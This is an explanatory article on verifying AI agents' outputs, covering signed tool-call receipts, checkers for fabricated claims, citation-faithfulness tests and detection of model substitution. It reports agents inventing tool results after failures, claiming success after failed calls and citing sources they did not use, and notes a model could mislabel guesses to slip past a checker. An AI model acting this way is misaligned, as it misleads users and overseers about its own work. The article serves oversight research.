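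### Five emails where the tool returned three

Suppose a user asks an agent to look for emails from Alice, and the model miscounts them. NabaOS would handle the request as follows:

1. The model requests an email search. The software runs it and gets three messages.
2. The software creates a receipt with the count, 3, and facts such as the sender, "Alice", and the subject, "Deadline update".
3. It gives the model the messages and the receipt's identifier, but not the key. It also tells the model to label each claim with the kind of evidence behind it.
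4. The model writes that Alice sent five emails, labels this as direct tool output and cites the receipt.
5. The checker finds the receipt, recomputes the code and compares 5 with 3.
6. The user sees the answer with a warning. A stricter setting, meant for uses such as financial trading, blocks the answer.

If the model had cited a search that never ran, the checker would have found no receipt in step 5.

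The labels come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the ways in which people can know things. NabaOS has six classes, each with its own check:

| Class | Example | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | Alice sent three emails | The same count and facts in the receipt |
| Inference | Alice seems worried | Emails from Alice in the receipt |
| Comparison | Alice writes more often than Bob | A valid comparison |
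| Outside source | Reuters expects interest rates to rise | A call that fetched a Reuters page |
| Absence | No emails matched | A result count of zero |
| Ungrounded | A claim with no evidence | Nothing, so it flags the claim |

These checks suit emails better than drug labels. The pharmacist's agent might fetch Redpharm's label and correctly report that its interaction table doesn't mention gabapentin. Because the search returned one result, the label, a checker that accepts claims of absence only when the result count is zero would flag this true statement. The checker might also miss a false statement about the label's wording, because a receipt records only a few facts from a long document. Basu acknowledges that a subtly misleading paraphrase may escape the check.

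### Tests on constructed answers

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were sound, and the other 1,200 each contained one of six types of planted error:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact, such as a changed name or price | 89.1% |
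| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Invented source address | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the sound answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. A small classifier that judged answers by features of their text caught 68% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound answers.

The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types average about 87%, even though each type had the same number of cases. With 200 cases per type, every rate should also be a multiple of 0.5%, but none is. Averaging over repeated runs could explain this, but the paper doesn't describe any. It also doesn't explain why nearly 6% of invented calls went undetected, when a missing receipt should be easy to spot. The checker may have failed to recognise some of the claims in the text.

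Planted errors are also easier to catch than natural ones. Basu created wrong counts by changing a number that the receipt also contains. An agent that misreads a drug label is unlikely to make a mistake that corresponds so directly to a field in the receipt, and Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler.

The checker also depends on the model's cooperation. About 92% of Claude's responses included the requested labels, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open models. NabaOS treats an unlabelled response as ungrounded. This is cautious, but it is a poor guide to whether the response is true, since 71.2% of ungrounded claims in the test were correct. A model could also label every guess as direct tool output, which would make inferences presented as facts much harder to detect.

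To catch invented addresses, NabaOS fetches each cited page again, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. It does the same for autonomous agents whose internal calls it can't record. The second fetch can fail because the site blocks the request or has changed the page. Like any link check, it can't show that the agent actually retrieved the page.

### Failures that look like successes

Agents also make things up when a tool call fails, without anyone planting the error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gave agents tools that failed in eight ways and counted how often they asserted values the tools had not returned. The overall rate was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with a prompt like those in deployed products.

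Almost all of these fabrications occurred when the tool reported success but returned nothing usable. When the tool withheld a value because the agent lacked permission, agents made up a value in 30 to 47% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the data was corrupted, the rate was 16 to 24%. When the tool reported a timeout or a server error, the rate never exceeded 1.2%.

A receipt that records only whether a call succeeded would therefore miss most of these inventions. The checker also needs the returned data, or at least facts extracted from it, to detect that a value in the answer did not come from the tool. Tool developers could prevent many of these errors more easily by having their tools return an explicit failure message.

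### A recorder in a separate process

NabaOS's shared-key codes don't give outsiders convincing proof. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a system that uses public-key signatures instead. The open-source software also keeps the signing key out of the agent's process, where a malicious plug-in might find it.

Epistemic Guard starts each MCP server itself and sits between the server and the agent. Before starting a server, it removes the signing key from the settings the server inherits. It then signs a receipt for every call and adds the receipt to a log in which later entries depend on earlier ones. Each receipt shows whether the call succeeded, the tool reported a failure, the server rejected the request or the server crashed midway. In tests, the log's checker rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered.

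A second program checks the agent's reply before the user sees it. A small language model looks for sentences that claim a completed action, such as sending a message. The program then searches for a receipt of a successful call that matches the action, the number of actions and any named file or address. The check takes about 18 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Epistemic Guard requires a receipt only when a sentence claims a completed action. If the pharmacist's agent wrote "I have updated the patient's record", the program would look for the update. But "the oxycodone label warns against gabapentin" reports what a source contains, so the program would probably let it through even if the agent had never opened the label. NabaOS, as Basu describes it, is closer to what the pharmacist needs. Its main function in Basu's paper is to check replies against receipts, but Maxwell writes that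 NabaOS does not do this, so the available software may differ from the published design.

Epistemic Guard was right about 233 (93.2%) of a fixed set of 250 replies, 122 of which contained unfounded claims. Two mid-sized language models acting as judges scored 86.8% and 86.4%, but Maxwell did not test the strongest commercial models. The set is also a weak test of receipts, because in 100 of the 250 cases the agent had no tools and so no receipts to compare. Epistemic Guard still scored 84.8% without using receipts.

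### Sixty live replies

Maxwell ran a smaller test with live tool calls. Two open models, from Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron families, used tools through the recorder and wrote 60 replies. Some calls succeeded, while others failed, crashed or acted on the wrong target. The faults were deliberate, but the models wrote their own replies, which makes this test more realistic than Basu's.

| | Flagged | Passed |
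|---|---|---|
| 26 replies with false claims | 25 | 1 |
| 34 sound replies | 13 | 21 |

The program caught 96% of the false claims, but it judged only 46 of the 60 replies (77%) correctly. Of the 38 alarms it raised, 13 were false. Receipts helped, because without them the program judged only 35 replies correctly.

Six of the false alarms involved tools whose names the program didn't recognise. The other seven were replies in which the agent honestly reported trying something and failing. The program treated the two halves of such a sentence separately, so it counted the attempt as a claim of success.

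Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each causes only one retry, whereas a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. This is reasonable for an automated system, although a retry might also lead an agent to change an honest report of failure. For a human reader, the alarms would be less useful than the table suggests, because 43% of the test replies contained a false claim. If only 10% did, the program would flag about 96 of 100 false replies and 344 of 900 sound ones at the same detection rates. Nearly four in five alarms would then be false, and a pharmacist would soon learn to ignore them.

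### One story on several websites

An agent can have a genuine signed record of every page it fetched and still overestimate its evidence. Suppose three health websites reprint one news agency's story about gabapentin. If the agent fetches all three and tells a pharmacist that three sources agree, it has counted one source three times.

Epistemic Guard tries to merge such copies before counting them. One of its measures breaks each page into overlapping runs of three words and compares the two sets of runs, *A* and *B*:

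overlap = (runs in both *A* and *B*) ÷ (runs in either *A* or *B*)

This measure requires an overlap of at least 0.25. The program also compares runs of four words, key terms and a compact fingerprint of the text.

Maxwell tested the method on 50 groups of copied stories at each of five levels of rewriting:

| Changes to the copies | Groups recognised as one source |
|---|---|
| New dateline or footer | 100% |
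| Light edits, about 15% | 100% |
| Intermediate edits, about 30% | 40% |
| Restructured clauses, about 45% | 0% |
| Heavy rewriting, over 80% | 0% |

A rough calculation shows why the method fails so suddenly. If an editor changes 15% of the words at random, the probability that a three-word run survives is 0.85³, or 0.61. For two texts of equal length, that gives an overlap of 0.61 ÷ (2 − 0.61), or about 0.44, well above the threshold. If the editor changes 30%, the probability falls to 0.34 and the overlap to about 0.21, just below the threshold.

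The method therefore works for stories that websites reprint with few changes, the purpose Maxwell gives for it. It offers little protection against websites that use language models to rewrite other people's articles, since three thorough rewrites of a false rumour would count as three sources. This gap is most serious for medical claims, because Epistemic Guard uses the number of independent sources to determine whether an agent may state a high-risk claim without hedging.

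### A shared format for receipts

If every tool has its own kind of receipt, an auditor needs different software for each one. AER-1, an Internet-Draft by Brennan Zambo, proposes a common format for records of tool calls. Maxwell cites version 26 of the draft as a work in progress. Epistemic Guard uses the format to record whether a call ran, its arguments, identifiers for the call and session, and hashes of the input and output.

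The draft comes with sample records for testing software. Epistemic Guard correctly accepted 22 valid samples and rejected 36 invalid ones. Pipelock, which screens agents' outgoing traffic, also produces AER-1 receipts, so an auditor could read records from both programs with the same software. But when Epistemic Guard converts one of its receipts to AER-1, the original signature and the receipt's place in the log remain in Epistemic Guard's own format. The auditor would still need the original log to check who signed the record and whether any entries are missing.

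Other drafts build on SCITT, an IETF design for transparency logs of signed statements. The IETF published the SCITT architecture in June 2026. Someone registers a statement with a log service and gets back proof that the log contains it. Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, proposes recording each of an agent's actions in a "capsule". Blocked and failed actions would get capsules too, because a log of successes alone can't show that a safeguard ever worked.

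The draft distinguishes an attempt from its result. If the pharmacist's agent requests a label and has not received a reply, the capsule's status is "dispatched". The status can be "confirmed" only if the capsule contains a hash of the reply, and a verifier must reject a confirmed capsule without one. A capsule also shows who vouches for the result, and a checkpoint that observed the action directly carries more weight than a program that only reported success.

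Anyone can check a capsule's signature, but Mih warns that a valid signature does not prove that the signer had authority to act for the organisation named in the record. A capsule in an outside log is stronger evidence than one that only its producer holds, because the producer can't later delete or backdate it. This would help expose a host that runs an agent ten times and shows only the most favourable answer. If the host had registered all ten runs as they happened, anyone who searched the log could find the other nine. But the host could instead run the agent ten times without registering anything, then repeat the favourable run from a saved copy and register only that.

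The proposal is still changing. Mih submitted version 06 as an individual on 24 November 2026, and it expires on 28 May 2027 unless somebody renews it. Software that follows this version can't verify capsules in the formats of the earliest versions, which is a problem for records that auditors may need years later. Mih's company, Action State Group, has written four implementations, all of them early releases. It also runs a public log, but a host that wanted independent evidence from that log would have to trust the company behind the format.

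*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) suggests adding two references to a capsule, one to the permission for the action and one to a record of where the agent got the belief it acted on. An auditor could then find, for example, that an agent made a permitted payment because of text from an untrusted tool. Rampalli stresses that a reference proves nothing until somebody checks the record it points to. This draft, dated July 2026, is also an individual proposal. It refers to an early version of the capsule format and expires on 6 January 2027.

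*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), a rival draft, lets the caller add a second signature to the same record. This makes it harder for either party to change its account later, but the two can still agree to sign a false record.

### Calls outside the record

A missing receipt proves that an agent made no call only if every call has to pass through the recorder. An agent that can run commands or use its own web browser can fetch a page without leaving a receipt. Maxwell therefore requires that the agent have no such route. The current version of Epistemic Guard works directly only with MCP servers on the same machine. A developer who uses a remote server has to connect it through a local program or record its calls inside the agent's own process, where the key has less protection.

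The recorder also can't check whether the server's reply is true. If an MCP server reports success for a search it never ran, the receipt will be valid even though its content is false. The same happens if BioMCP supplies an outdated label, or if an attacker replaces the reply on its way to the recorder. A receipt therefore doesn't establish authenticity; the agent would need a signed document or a web proof for that. A receipt also can't show whether the model used the page after receiving it.

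The most serious limit is that the host runs the recorder and controls the key. Epistemic Guard hides the key from the model and the tools, but if the key is in a file, other programs under the same user account can read it. Maxwell therefore recommends a separate account or container when the machine runs untrusted code. Neither measure stops a host from deliberately signing a record of a search that never happened. *CATP* (2026), which describes a similar system for recording whether an agent's actions had permission, acknowledges that its receipts can't independently prove the host's honesty or the order of events.

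*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes moving the signing to the service that receives the call, which then publishes the signed receipt in a public log. The host can't forge this receipt without the service's key. But DailyMed would have to sign a receipt for every agent that requested a label, and a website that didn't add signing would leave no receipts.

A hospital that runs its own agent needs this protection less, because it can already use a recorder on its own machines to catch a model that invents a search.

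## Can anyone show that an agent used the source it fetched?

A web proof could show that DailyMed sent the oxycodone label, and a record of the request to the model could show that the model received it. Neither would show that the label affected the answer. A model that learned about oxycodone and gabapentin in training can write the warning from memory, then link to whichever fetched page fits.

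Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) named this behaviour post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model fetched passages to answer from.) They call a citation correct if the page supports the sentence, and faithful only if the model also relied on the page. By their measure, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, although the highest figures came from a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

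An agent that answers from memory may keep giving the old advice after a drug label changes, and still link to the label. A pharmacist might not mind that the answer came from memory, as long as the linked page agrees with it.

### Changing the fact on the page

One simple test is to change the page and see whether the agent's answer reflects the change. Redpharm's interaction table advises against oxycodone for 14 days after treatment with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor. A tester could save a copy of the label, change 14 to 16 wherever the rule appears, give the copy to the agent and ask how long to wait. If the agent answers "16 days", it took the number from the page. If it answers "14 days", it probably took the number from memory, even if it cites the page.

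Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six open models, using 800 factual questions with five passages each. Their software looked for a number or date that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. One model said the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the altered text gave 1866. The same model followed an altered passage about the first iPhone and dated it to 1967. That date is wrong, but the citation correctly shows where it came from.

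| Model | Answers that kept the original value | Share of those answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The two smallest models often gave no citations. The other four added citations to answers from memory about as often as to answers from the page, so readers can't tell from a link whether an answer came from the page or from memory.

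The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. The table covers changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, and with changes of more than a century it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The small changes probably give the fairest measure, because rejecting an absurd date is reasonable.

Small oversights can also distort the test. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the model the true year. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

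A more capable model may detect that a source has been altered. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer repeated the false value but included an objection to it. For example, when the passages dated the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the answer gave that date with a warning that it could be an error. All six models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which might detect an altered drug label more often.

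Abbas and colleagues tried four programs that judge whether a passage supports a sentence, and none detected answers given from memory reliably better than guessing. They argue that this is inevitable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But in this experiment the altered passages contradicted those answers, so a better checker should have caught many of them. The argument is stronger for everyday use, where the page and the model's memory usually agree, leaving no contradiction to find.

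### Moving a citation with four words

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) updates a 2024 experiment by Wallat and colleagues to test how models choose their citations. A model answers a question from five passages, with one citation per sentence. The software then adds four words from the answer to a passage the model did not cite, and the model answers again.

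In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Khan and Bhuyan subtract the citations that the passage would have received anyway:

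effect = P(model cites the passage | words added) − P(model cites the passage | no words added)

In their main test the second term is zero, because they chose passages that the model had not cited. The effect for Qwen2.5-7B was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The subtraction matters more in another version, where they added the words to a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage in 100% of cases without the added words and in 79 to 90% with them, so the added words did not raise the rate.

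They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully overall, and one, R-Search, was slightly worse. The experiment could have missed differences of less than about seven percentage points, and it gave every model the same passages instead of letting the agents search. Still, it suggests that rewarding correct answers does not teach an agent to cite the sources it used.

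The test shows that a model may choose a citation by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have got the answer about Ledger from the right article both times. The new citation was poor, but the added words did make the Batman passage support the answer somewhat.

### Removing a passage

Another approach is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes:

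contribution of passage *i* = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except *i*)

Suppose a model gives the sentence about waiting 14 days a probability of 0.80 with the label and 0.10 without it. The label's contribution is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, or 2.08. A second model has the same label and writes the same sentence, but it learned the rule in training. Its probability falls only from 0.80 to 0.76 without the label, so the label's contribution is 0.05.

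Removing one passage at a time also misses duplicates. If two pages contain the same rule, the model can still read it on one when the other is gone. ContextCite, a method from 2024, therefore removes random combinations of passages, usually in 32 to 256 runs, and fits a simple formula to the results:

score of the answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if passage *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight *w*ᵢ is that passage's contribution. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how to estimate the effect of removing each passage with a limited number of runs. *Tokengeist* (2026) extends attribution to long conversations, where an agent's answer may depend on an earlier message that itself depended on a fetched page. Tracing this chain backwards one step at a time improved ContextCite's results for all four models tested.

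*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) points out that ContextCite needs the model's full output probabilities. The companies behind the leading closed models do not provide these, so the pharmacist could not use ContextCite on most commercial agents.

A low score is harder to interpret. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on certain documents and compared how four methods ranked the same passages before and after training. With Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because the passages still contained the evidence. But if the question is whether the model used a passage, a lower score could be correct, since the trained model may no longer need it. The score alone does not show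 whether the passage was irrelevant or the model had already learned its contents.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether such methods could tell answers from memory apart from answers from the page. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model they tried. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages, at the exact position of the disputed number, worked better and averaged 0.79. Even so, no more than 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory. Whether that is good enough depends on the relative cost of the errors. If missing an answer from memory is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when

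share of correct flags > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

If the two errors are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are correct, which none of the six models achieved. If a missed answer is three times as bad, a quarter is enough, but flagging still didn't help with three of the six.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal shows what a model knew rather than what it used. In 220 cases Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value with no passages, but in 191 of these it followed the altered passage. Removing the passage would have suggested that it didn't matter, even though altering it usually changed the answer. The result from altering the passage is more important for the pharmacist, because an agent that follows changes to the page is likely to follow the next version of the label.

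### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text. When researchers gave models an unrelated passage and asked about facts the models knew, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory. This is correct because the passage could not have supplied the facts, and it shows that the probe does not just detect whether a passage is present.

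To train and test a probe, researchers need cases where they already know the source of the answer, such as when the model never learned the fact or the passage doesn't contain it. The pharmacist's case is harder because the label and the model's memory may agree, and then nobody has an independent record of the true source to check the probe against. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, so the user of a commercial agent would have to trust the company to run it and report the result. Abbas and colleagues did not include methods of this kind in their comparison, so it's unclear whether such methods would do better.

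### Asking the model for its reasons

If the pharmacist asks the agent why it gave its answer, the request can change the answer. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a rationale before they chose changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices.

Models can also write their reasoning to fit a conclusion they have already reached. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models strongly favored an answer from the start, they mostly gave it with or without written reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning often had little effect, although, according to the study, that does not necessarily make it unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan cite VERITAS, a 2025 study in which the written reasoning of two search agents did not always match their searches or their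 answers.

None of these studies measures how often a model correctly names the page it used. A stated reason can still be useful because it can be tested. If the agent says it took "14 days" from the label, the tester can change the label and ask again.

### Answers that software assembles

Developers can avoid part of the problem by not letting the model write the important words. For example, the agent's software can divide the label into numbered passages and restrict the model's reply to a passage number and the positions where a quotation begins and ends. The software then copies those characters from the saved label into the answer and adds the link. If the model picks the wrong positions, the pharmacist gets the wrong text, but it still comes from the label.

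This guarantees that the quoted words came from the page and that the link leads to the right document, but not that the page determined the conclusion. The model may have decided from memory that the combination is dangerous and then looked for a sentence to support that. If the developer lets the model add a summary, the summary can also come from memory.

In a weaker version, the model writes freely, and software then searches the fetched pages for the best match to each sentence and cites it. This prevents invented links. But because the software adds the citations afterwards, a citation can be correct even if the cited page had no influence on the answer.

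### Linking a number to its calculation

DREAMS, a system at the University of Michigan, uses agents to run simulations of materials. An early version invented results, did calculations in the model's text when it should have used a tool, and reported success after a tool had reported failure. The university's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes safeguards that link every reported number to the calculation behind it. The safeguards are still in development and are not part of the published DREAMS paper.

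One of its examples is a report on the lattice constant of lithium, the length of the repeating unit in its crystal. The number goes through these steps:

1. Before each calculation, the agent has to explain every setting and name the study that the calculation belongs to. The tools require both fields.
2. When a tool finishes, the software stores the result with its settings, the agent's reasons and references to the earlier results behind it. The stored result gets a unique reference, and only a tool call can create one.
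3. A person marks the settings that strongly affect the outcome as sensitive. For each of these the agent must cite an earlier result, and the software checks that the result exists and has the same value.
4. The references form a graph, which a reader can follow from the report to the final calculation and back to the starting inputs.
5. Every number claimed in the report needs a reference. A supervisor decides in advance which results the report has to include, so the agent can't leave out an inconvenient one.
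6. A second language model, the judge, goes through the graph and considers whether each source makes sense. For example, it rejects a setting that cites a test of some other setting.

The team tested the judge on 62 sound cases and 83 convincing fakes, including invented numbers passed through a calculator to look computed. Claude Fable 5 approved 3 fakes and wrongly flagged 1 sound case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 1 fake but flagged 10 sound cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 7 fakes and flagged 8 sound cases. The team used the same cases to adjust the judge's instructions, so the judge may do worse on new fakes. Their heading "the agent cannot fabricate results" is too strong, since each of the five judge models approved at least one fake. In one run, the judge accounted for about 10% of all the text the models processed.

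A matching value does not always prove that the agent relied on an earlier result. The agent could choose a round number from memory and then find an earlier result that happens to equal it, which would be post-rationalization. This is much less likely when the value is a simulation result with several decimal places.

The graph would suit some parts of a drug label better than others. Software could check "14 days" against a stored passage, but the judge would have to decide whether the agent had fairly paraphrased a warning about gabapentin. Michigan's description also mentions no signatures, so a host could alter the graph before showing it to an outsider.

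### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

Whether an agent had used a source it fetched became a public dispute in September 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that AI agents had discovered an enzyme system in DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system sits beside a series of DNA repeats, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

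Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist on a University of Copenhagen team, said the team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team had not published the work, but it had shared unpublished information with Claude, which it regularly used to write code and draft manuscripts, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

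Mestre said his team had already discovered the pattern Anthropic announced, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. He was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on the team's conversations, and he said he would stop using Claude.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, but acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Its technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

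Both accounts could be true, because the repeats are in the DNA and two groups could find them independently. As of 3 October, Bot Mutiny had found no evidence in the reporting that settled how Claude came to flag the system.

Different records would help with each way the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents:

- *Through training.* An auditor could search Anthropic's training data for the team's text, including "jumbotrons", its nickname for the enzymes. To trust a search that found nothing, the auditor would need evidence that the data was complete, such as a hash that Anthropic had published before the dispute.
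- *Through the agents' inputs.* The technical report counts 949 agent sessions. Full logs would show what text each agent received and which DNA sequences it had examined before it flagged the repeats.
- *Through people.* Records of staff access to user conversations, together with every version of the prompts, would show whether anyone on the biology team could have passed on the idea.

If all these records were complete and contained no trace of the Copenhagen work, that would be strong evidence that the agents did not use it. Finding the team's text in the training data would be less conclusive, because it would show only that Claude could have learned the idea, not that the agents relied on it. Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before the team first discussed the enzymes with Claude. If that model also found the repeats, the conversations were not necessary for the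 discovery, but the newer model might still have used them.

### What a signature would have to cover

A signature can cover a page, a request or an answer because each exists as data. But whether an agent used a page also depends on what the model would have written if the page had been different. An ordinary run doesn't produce that alternative answer, so there is nothing to sign. None of the signed documents, web proofs or receipts now available shows that an agent used the page it fetched.

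A verifier could get the missing answer by running the agent twice, once with the real label and once with an altered one. A trusted execution environment could sign both runs if the model ran inside it. The host must not choose the alteration, because it could pick one it already knows the model will follow. The verifier could choose it after the host has committed to the first answer. Many agents' answers also vary at random, so the verifier would have to run each version several times or fix the random choices.

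The signed result would show that the answer followed the page in this test. If the answer stayed the same, the model might have ignored the page, or it might have noticed that the new number was wrong. The test would at least double the computation needed for an answer, and add more for an agent whose later searches depend on what it reads first. An auditor could use less computation by testing a sample of questions and signing the share of answers that followed their sources. The pharmacist would then know how often the agent follows its sources, but not whether it did so this time.

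If software copies a quotation into an answer, a signature could verify the source of that single answer without a second run. A web proof would show that DailyMed sent the label, and an attestation of the copying software would show that the quoted words came from that label. The pharmacist would still have to decide whether the quotation answers the question.

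## How can an outsider check which model and code produced an answer?

A host can swap in a cheaper model without changing anything the pharmacist sees, and asking the model its name is little help. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each, through interfaces where the request specifies the model. Only 20 of the 250 replies (8%) named the exact model. More than half gave part of the answer, such as the developer or the model family, and 35.6% were wrong. All ten replies from DeepSeek V4 Flash named GPT-4o mini, and all ten from Claude Sonnet 5 named GPT-5, so a customer who believed them would wrongly accuse an honest service of fraud.

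*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and suggests that developers fine-tune their models on a lot of text from the best-known labs. Four older reasoning models did better in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), identifying the right family in 314 of 320 trials, though they never gave their exact names. Even if a model always named itself correctly, its answer would prove little, because the host can put any name in the model's hidden instructions.

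### Tests of resold models

Many people use commercial models through resellers, which charge less or serve countries that the developers don't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. The researchers tested three of them, with eight models each, by comparing replies to a set of questions with the typical replies of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was a model other than the one advertised. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

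Not all 11 cases are evidence of cheating. In four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which a reseller has little reason to supply. In a trial with known models, the matching method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the replies from all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash more closely than any other model. The resellers may have served the right model with different settings, which would be just as bad for a pharmacist relying on the answers as a different model.

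Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price gave results noticeably different from the real model's for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, this gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). When the researchers retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven switched between passing and failing, so a reseller that passes one test may fail a later one.

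Five resellers also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (words or pieces of words) than the official service did for identical requests. Hidden instructions could explain the extra tokens, but so could a different way of counting them. Four resellers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools.

Such tests are becoming easier to run. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) describes one that needs only five simple multiple-choice questions and 250 requests. It compares how often the service picks each option with how often the real model does. The test can also reject a service that runs the right model with altered settings. But any test of this kind assesses a service over many requests, so it can't show which model produced the one answer the pharmacist received. A host that recognised the test questions could also send only those to the real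 model.

### Hardware that signs what it runs

A trusted execution environment can tie a single answer to a particular program. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens what an agent receives, does and writes. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro hardware:

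1. The developer publishes a wrapper program, which contains the guardrail and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent.
2. As the wrapper loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement, *m*.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. This comes after the measurement, so *m* does not cover the agent.
4. The wrapper passes the user's question *x* to the agent, screens the reply *r*, and computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*).
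5. The hardware signs a document that contains *m* and *d*, with a key whose certificate leads back to Amazon.
6. The user checks the signature, computes the hash of the published wrapper and compares it with *m*, then does the same for the question and reply and compares the result with *d*.

If *m* differs, the host ran another program. If *d* differs, somebody changed the question or the reply. Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the reply 100 times. The checks caught every change.

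Generating a reply took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine, for example 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing added a tenth of a second, and checking took about 5 milliseconds. The rented computer cost 18.5 times as much, because the protected area has to hold a small operating system and everything else the program needs in memory. The price was still only 19 cents an hour, a small expense for a hospital.

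GPT-5.1 answered from a service outside the protected area, so the signed document could show which program called that service but not which model the service ran. If the service were one of the resellers above, the pharmacist still could not tell which model had answered.

To cover the model as well, a company has to run it on hardware that can sign statements about it, such as some of Nvidia's AI processors. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read customers' data. One of its main aims is to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such schemes depend on specific chips and do not extend to other AI processors, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

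### When nobody has read the code

As with a hardware relay, a matching hash for a secret program shows the pharmacist only that the same program ran today as yesterday.

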